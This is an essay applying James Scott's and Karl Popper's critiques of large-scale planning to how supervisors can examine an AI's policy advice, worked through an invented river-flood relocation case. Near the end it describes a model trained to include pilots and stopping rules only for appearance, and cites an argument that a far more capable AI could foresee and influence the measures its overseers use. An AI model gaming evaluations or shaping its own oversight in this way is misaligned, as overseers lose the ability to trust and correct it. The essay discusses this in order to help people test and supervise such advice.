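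Alexander also objects that "technocracy" combines several separate choices, such as whether experts or the public should decide, and whether to use fixed rules or human judgment. A fixed rule can protect people from biased officials. American politicians often draw election districts in strange shapes to help their own party, and a rule requiring compact districts would limit them. A programmer who had worked on redistricting for Florida's senate commented on Astral Codex Ten that such a rule had obstructed partisan legislators there. Another commenter pointed out that someone still has to make the political choice of whether to count children, prisoners and noncitizens.

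Weyl replied in *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy* that he designs such rules himself and objects only to designers who will not explain them to people who think differently. He also said that decades of community activism, not experts, produced the idea of desegregation. Alexander answered that activists had campaigned for Soviet communism too, which did not make collective farms any less top-down.

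Alexander is right that a popular movement can demand a plan that the state then imposes by force. But Weyl's point still matters because of where the reformers got their information. The Black parents who brought the school cases knew from experience what segregation did to their children. The planners of the Soviet wheat farm worked in a Chicago hotel room and asked no one who would live with the result. Strange Loop Canon's *On Scott contra Weyl* criticizes Alexander's choice of examples and argues that success also depends on whether people can carry out a policy and understand it.

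Weyl's essay applies the same reasoning to AI. He argues that even a "good" AI would be a formal system built by a narrow group from its own idea of what is good. He compares trying to align a very powerful AI with human interests to searching for a benevolent dictator, and would rather build institutions that stop any system from holding that much power. He also wants people to be able to see an AI's goals and the ways it can fail. Current models learn from the writing of far more people than this suggests, but a company still decides how to train them.

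### Failed means and wrong ends

Scott explains why plans fail to achieve their aims, and his explanation applies equally to good and bad aims. Nyerere wanted rural people to have schools and clean water, which few would call wrong, but his methods ruined many of the people he meant to help.

A government can also carry out a wrong aim efficiently. Between the 1930s and the 1970s, Sweden sterilized about 63,000 people under laws that drew on eugenics, the belief that the state should improve the population by controlling who has children. Many agreed only under pressure. Sweden was a democracy with a free press, and doctors and local officials often proposed people they knew for the operation. The program largely did what its designers intended. A supervisor who asked only whether the plan used local knowledge would have found little wrong with it.

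Voter registration in the American South shows how local discretion can serve a bad end. County officials chose the questions in literacy tests and judged the answers, and they used this freedom to keep Black citizens from voting. In 1965 Congress corrected this wrong with a uniform rule that took discretion away from local officials. It suspended the tests in most of the South and allowed the government to send federal examiners. The share of eligible Black citizens registered in Mississippi rose from about 7 percent to about 60 percent by 1967.

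The recommendation to end caseworkers' discretion in Los Angeles could therefore be a correction or a mistake. If the agency discovered that its caseworkers had been passing over Black applicants whose needs were as great as other applicants', a uniform rule could end that unfairness. But more tenancies might fail because the rule ignored what caseworkers knew about each person. Scott's account would help the agency foresee those failures. The agency would still need a moral argument to decide how many failed tenancies to accept for the sake of equal treatment, and Scott's account does not supply one.

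## How to examine an AI recommendation with Scott's account

A supervisor who doesn't know the right moral answer can still find out what a recommendation is based on, who would enforce it and how anyone would notice if it failed. Scott's account suggests five questions to ask, and an invented case shows what good and bad answers look like.

Suppose a regional government asks a language model how to stop people from dying in floods. The region has 120 villages of about 400 people each, scattered along a river, and floods kill about 30 people a year. The model recommends moving all 48,000 people to four planned towns on higher ground within three years. It predicts that the move will prevent 27 of the 30 yearly deaths and put every family near a clinic and a secondary school. Nyerere wanted similar things for rural Tanzania. That similarity is a reason to examine the plan closely, but it doesn't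 prove that the plan is bad.

### What does the proposal measure and leave out?

The supervisor can start by asking for a list of every quantity the model used, with its source and date. This model used flood depths, house locations, building costs and distances to clinics. It had no data on where people fish, graze animals or bury their dead, and its land records listed owners but not the families who rent.

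Every large plan has such gaps. Scott says that planners have to design for "abstract" people, who need a certain amount of floor space and clean water but have no tastes, history or opinions. So gaps alone don't make an answer bad. An answer is bad if it claims that the analysis is comprehensive, or that the omissions are minor without estimating how minor.

Scott suggests imagining two maps of a neighborhood. One shows the streets and the routes planners intended. The other traces everything people do there, such as walking the dog, visiting friends and taking shortcuts. The region could draw a rough version of the second map by following 20 households for a week in each season. Suppose it finds that farmers walk to their fields twice a day at planting time. If the nearest planned town is 9 kilometers from those fields, farmers who moved there would travel 36 kilometers a day.

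The model may also have left out whole options. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) compared eight families of language models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. The researchers collected 51,200 answers to 64 wordings of a request for solutions to poverty and homelessness. After this training, the models' suggestions were less varied. The odds that an answer mentioned universal basic income were about 27 times higher, and the odds that it mentioned reform of landlords' practices were about 22 times lower. On climate change, the models mentioned renewable energy more and political or economic change less.

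The trained models in the poverty comparison were also larger, so training may not explain the whole difference. A shorter list of options can also be a better one, but nobody can tell from a single recommendation which options have dropped out. On climate, asking a model to brainstorm before answering recovered some of the variety. In the flood case, asking for ten different approaches might produce sirens, raised shelters and houses on stilts.

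### What would its author accept as evidence of failure?

Before anyone moves, the supervisor should have the model give predictions with dates and numbers, and list the results that would justify withdrawing the plan. The model first replies that success requires sustained commitment and that residents may need several years to adapt. This answer is bad because no result in the next few years could show that the plan had failed. A useful answer would be that the plan has failed if more than a fifth of the families have moved back after two years.

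The choice of measure matters as much as the threshold. If the regional government judges success by the number of families moved, its officials will move families, as Tanzania's did, whether or not the wells work. Neither the model nor the relocation office should choose the measures or collect the figures.

### Who can compel compliance?

Here the supervisor can request a list of every law, payment and public service that the plan relies on, and a description of what happens to a family that stays. In the model's answer the move is voluntary, but under its budget the village schools close in the second year and flood relief ends for anyone outside the towns. Officials in Tanzania's Dodoma region similarly hinted that famine relief would depend on moving. An answer is bad if the plan's summary describes the move as voluntary but its budget makes it compulsory, and the supervisor will find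 this only by reading both.

### Who can refuse, leave or appeal?

A family might want to refuse the move, go back after trying it, or appeal against the house it gets. For appeals, the supervisor needs to know who decides, how quickly, and whether the move stops in the meantime. A complaint form that goes to the relocation office is a bad answer, and so is a progress report that records refusals as delays. A family can go back only if its old house is still standing and it still has its fields. But under the first proposal, officials demolish each house within a month and turn the fields into a flood reserve.

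The supervisor should also check who is refusing. A village head may turn down the move for everyone, even if tenants and young women would gladly leave. Officials should therefore ask each adult in private.

### Whose practical knowledge did it use?

A good answer identifies who took part, what they said and at least one thing in the plan that changed as a result. The model's answer refers to hundreds of studies of relocation and "community perspectives". It is a bad answer because none of them came from this river. When officials talk to farmers and fishers, they learn that the slow yearly floods leave the silt that makes the fields fertile, and that most deaths come from flash floods at night, when nobody is awake to give a warning.

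Villagers have gaps in their knowledge too. A flood with a 1 percent chance of happening in any year has a 26 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰) of happening at least once in 30 years, so someone who has lived by the river for 30 years has probably never seen one. A hydrologist can estimate how high the water would rise, and that estimate belongs in the plan even if it is higher than any flood the villagers remember.

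### Scott's four rules and Popper's forerunner

Scott closes his book with four rules for making development plans less prone to disaster. He assumes that planners don't know enough. He admired a leaflet from Yale's health clinic that advised people to eat as varied a diet as possible, because researchers would probably discover more essential nutrients and a varied diet was likely to contain them already.

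The first rule is to take small steps and watch what happens before planning the next one. The second is to favor reversibility, which in the flood case means leaving the old houses up. The third is to plan on surprises, for example by building houses that a family can enlarge or divide. The fourth is to plan on human inventiveness, assuming that the people who live with a design will learn how to improve it. A town with spare land and few rules about its use gives residents room to make such improvements.

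Scott also suggests judging any institution by how far it promises to increase the skills, knowledge and responsibility of the people in it. He accepts that this cannot be the only test. For example, a siren that sounds at the right moment is worth having even if it teaches nobody anything.

Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, had argued for small steps, which he called piecemeal social engineering, half a century earlier in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, reformers should change one institution at a time, test the change and adjust it. If they change many at once, they cannot tell which change caused which result. Popper also thought that remaking a whole society requires so much power that the planners end up silencing the critics whose reports they need.

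Popper wanted policy to aim at reducing suffering, because people agree about misery more easily than about happiness. Preventing flood deaths fits that aim. But his distinction between piecemeal and utopian planning can be hard to apply from a distance. When he wrote the book, he counted at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal. A supervisor should therefore look at how many people each step affects and whether anyone can reverse it, whatever the plan is called.

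### When small steps mislead

Some reforms work only when carried out in full. In 1967 Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in a single night, because a trial in which some drivers switched first would have killed many people. A small trial can also fail for reasons that would not affect the full plan. For example, a new town of 400 people is too small to support a clinic or a market, so its residents might leave even if the same town would have suited 4,000 people.

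In *The Open Society as an Enemy*, the philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander (2024) argues that Popper overlooked a middle course between fixing one problem and rebuilding society, which is to tackle a set of connected problems together. Suppose a flood-prone village's welfare stands at 50. Moving the houses away from the floods lowers it to 40 if nothing else is done, because the fields are now too far away. Building only a road to the fields lowers it to 45, because the road costs money and the floods continue. Doing both raises it to 70. A government that requires each step to raise welfare on its own will stay at 50. J. McKenzie Alexander cites Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal and the British government's reforms after 1945 as successful packages of connected changes.

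But nobody knows beforehand that the package is worth 70. A confident planner will always believe that the losses will soon lead to something better. Both of Alexander's examples also came from elected governments with wide support, which could drop the parts that failed. His argument is a good reason to test a whole package in one place, but a much weaker reason to impose it everywhere.

Delay has victims too. If the plan is sound, a two-year pilot costs 54 lives that the towns would have saved. If it is unsound, suppose that moving everyone at once would cost 200 lives through hunger and disease before the government could undo it. Let p be the probability that the plan is sound, and assume that a pilot would always give the right answer. Going ahead at once then saves more lives only if

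54p > 200(1 − p)

which means that p must be above 79 percent. Sirens and raised shelters change the calculation. If they prevent 18 of the 30 yearly deaths, the pilot costs only 18 lives in total, and p must be above 92 percent. They also weaken the case for moving at all, because the towns would then save only 9 more lives a year.

A supervisor who marks down every radical proposal will reject some correct ones, as she would have if she had judged past reforms by Scott's conditions alone. She will find it hard to learn from these mistakes because she can see when an approved plan fails, but not what a rejected one would have achieved. She can keep a list of rejected proposals and check what happened where other governments tried something similar. She can also ask the five questions about the present arrangement. In the villages, nobody has said how many deaths would show that leaving things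 alone has failed, and poor families who want to move cannot.

### The revised proposal

After these questions, the government asks the model for a new plan.

| | First proposal | Revised proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who moves | All 120 villages in three years | 10 villages, by lottery among 20 volunteers |
| Protection for those who stay | None | Sirens and raised shelters within a year |
| Old houses and fields | Houses demolished, fields in a flood reserve | Families keep both for five years |
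| Village schools and relief | End in the second year | Continue |
| Design of the town | One grid for every town | Residents place houses, sheds and boat landings |
| Who judges the results | The relocation office | A university team and elected villagers |

Under the revised plan's stopping rule, the government will build no more towns if, after two years, more than 20 percent of the families have gone back, or if their food consumption has fallen by more than 10 percent relative to the ten villages that lost the lottery. The comparison matters because a drought would hurt both groups. The government also agrees to sign no contracts for further towns until the university has published the results, because it would be unlikely to follow the rule if that meant breaking expensive contracts.

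The pilot can reveal hunger, debt and homesickness, but the estimate of lives saved still has to come from hydrologists. At the old death rate, floods would kill about 5 of the 4,000 people in the comparison villages over two years, and perhaps none if the weather is mild, which is too few for a reliable comparison. Because the families will be volunteers, good results would give the government good reason to offer the move to other villages that want it, but little evidence about how people would fare if forced to go.

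### What remains a dispute about values

Suppose the pilot succeeds, and the model then recommends moving every family with children, even if the parents object. The stated reason is that a child's safety matters more than an adult's attachment to a place. This could be a sound moral correction to a custom of leaving such choices to parents, or it could be a mistake stated with confidence.

The five questions can improve the argument without settling it. Sirens and shelters reduce a villager's average yearly risk of dying in a flood from 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 4,000, which weakens the model's case for forcing villagers to leave. But no measurement shows how much risk parents may accept on a child's behalf, or whether taxpayers must keep rescuing adults who choose to stay. Scott's account is better at explaining why plans miss their goals than at showing which goals are wrong, so the region's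 voters and courts will have to argue about these matters themselves. The supervisor can make sure that the model's output presents them as choices and doesn't build an assumption about them into a prediction.

### When a model has learned to look careful

Developers who know that supervisors prefer plans with pilots and stopping rules can train models to include them. A model rewarded for including them may learn to add them to any plan, even if the stopping rule could never take effect, such as a pause if 90 percent of families leave. Rewarding a measure often makes it less reliable, and this applies to Scott's questions as much as to harvest figures.

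A supervisor can test whether the model's caution responds to evidence by giving it several versions of the flood case. In some, five neighboring regions have already moved similar villages and published good results, while in others nobody has tried. The model should propose a larger first step when the record is strong. If it recommends starting with ten villages every time, its caution is a matter of style. The supervisor should also check claims that the text alone can't confirm, for instance by asking the fishers whether they said what the model reports.

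Such checks get harder as the adviser becomes more capable than the people supervising it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of legitimate government rest on an unstated assumption that rulers and ruled can understand one another. When they can, one check can make up for the weakness of another. A central bank can be secretive, for example, but legislators can still judge whether it met its inflation target and replace its leaders if it did not. Rost thinks these checks would fail together if an AI system were far more capable than its overseers, because each depends on the overseers' ability to evaluate the system's work. The system could even foresee and influence the measures they used to judge it.

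Rost considers a superintelligent system with binding powers, which is very different from a flood adviser. But a government that cannot evaluate advice and always follows it has given the adviser authority in practice. That authority can also spread lawfully. If the model does well on floods, officials may consult it on crops and then on schools, and each decision will look sensible.

Of the five questions, the one about omissions would become the hardest to answer, because the adviser might know of gaps that no overseer could think of. The questions about force and refusal would remain easier, since anyone can find out whether a family may keep its house. Overseers can also judge results without following the reasoning. Rost draws here on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that people may rely on an authority if its directives help them do what they already had reason to do. They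 can learn this from its record, but only if they can tell what would have happened without its advice. Here, they can tell by looking at the ten villages that lost the lottery.

### Advice without a planner

No such comparison is possible if everyone takes the same advice. Suppose the government does nothing, but thousands of families each ask an AI assistant whether to leave the river. It sensibly advises most of them to leave, and 70 percent of the families go. The schools and the boat service then close, so the rest have to follow. The result is much like the first proposal, but there is no budget to examine, no official who ordered the move and no office to hear appeals.

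Checking the answers one by one would not reveal the problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), a study of AI coding assistants, points out that audits usually check whether a recommendation suits the person who receives it, and rarely check what happens when many people adopt the same acceptable recommendation. The study found that assistants seem to make programmers' style more uniform while leaving their broader approaches to a problem varied. But in programming contests where the entries were more alike, scores fell further as a group when organizers switched to data the contestants had not seen.

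In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) think that people worry too much about shared algorithms in general. Critics say, for example, that more people will be shut out of work if all employers use the same hiring algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of people without jobs depends on the number of jobs, so a shared algorithm mostly changes who gets hired. The flood case is different because the number of places is not fixed. Each family that leaves makes the village less livable for the others.

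They take two other worries more seriously. Separate decision-makers bring more independent information, although a single system that pooled all of it could do even better. A shared adviser may also explore too little. Suppose that regions have tried planned towns 50 times, with success in 60 percent of cases, and houses on stilts twice, with one success. An adviser that always recommends the option with the best record will choose towns every time, and nobody will learn whether stilts are better. One standard remedy adds a bonus for uncertainty:

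score = average result + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of trials and n is the number for that option. Towns score about 1.0 and stilts about 2.5, so stilts come next. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that people would accept such an adviser, because nobody wants to take a worse bet to benefit strangers. A government could pay volunteers to take the worse bet. It could also ask a popular assistant the same question a thousand times, with different family details, and publish the answers, so that people could at least see what plan they add up to, even though nobody designed it.

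Another remedy is to divide decisions among many bodies. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had run for generations, and found eight features that the lasting ones tended to share. For example, the people affected could help change the rules, the monitors answered to the users, and small bodies belonged to larger ones. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, uses these features to classify cooperatives, public computing programs and other ways of running AI collectively. In the flood region, each village could decide for itself whether to move, while a river council ran the sirens and stopped any village from building an embankment that pushed water onto its neighbors.

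Garrido-Merchán does not test whether such arrangements produce better advice, and he calls the concentration of computing power a serious obstacle. If 120 village committees consult the same model, its errors may affect all their votes. Peter and colleagues favor many specialized models, because one trained for climate questions kept more variety than the general ones. They tested only one specialized model, and it was still skewed toward some topics. The villages could get some variety more easily if each committee wrote down its own options before asking a model for any.
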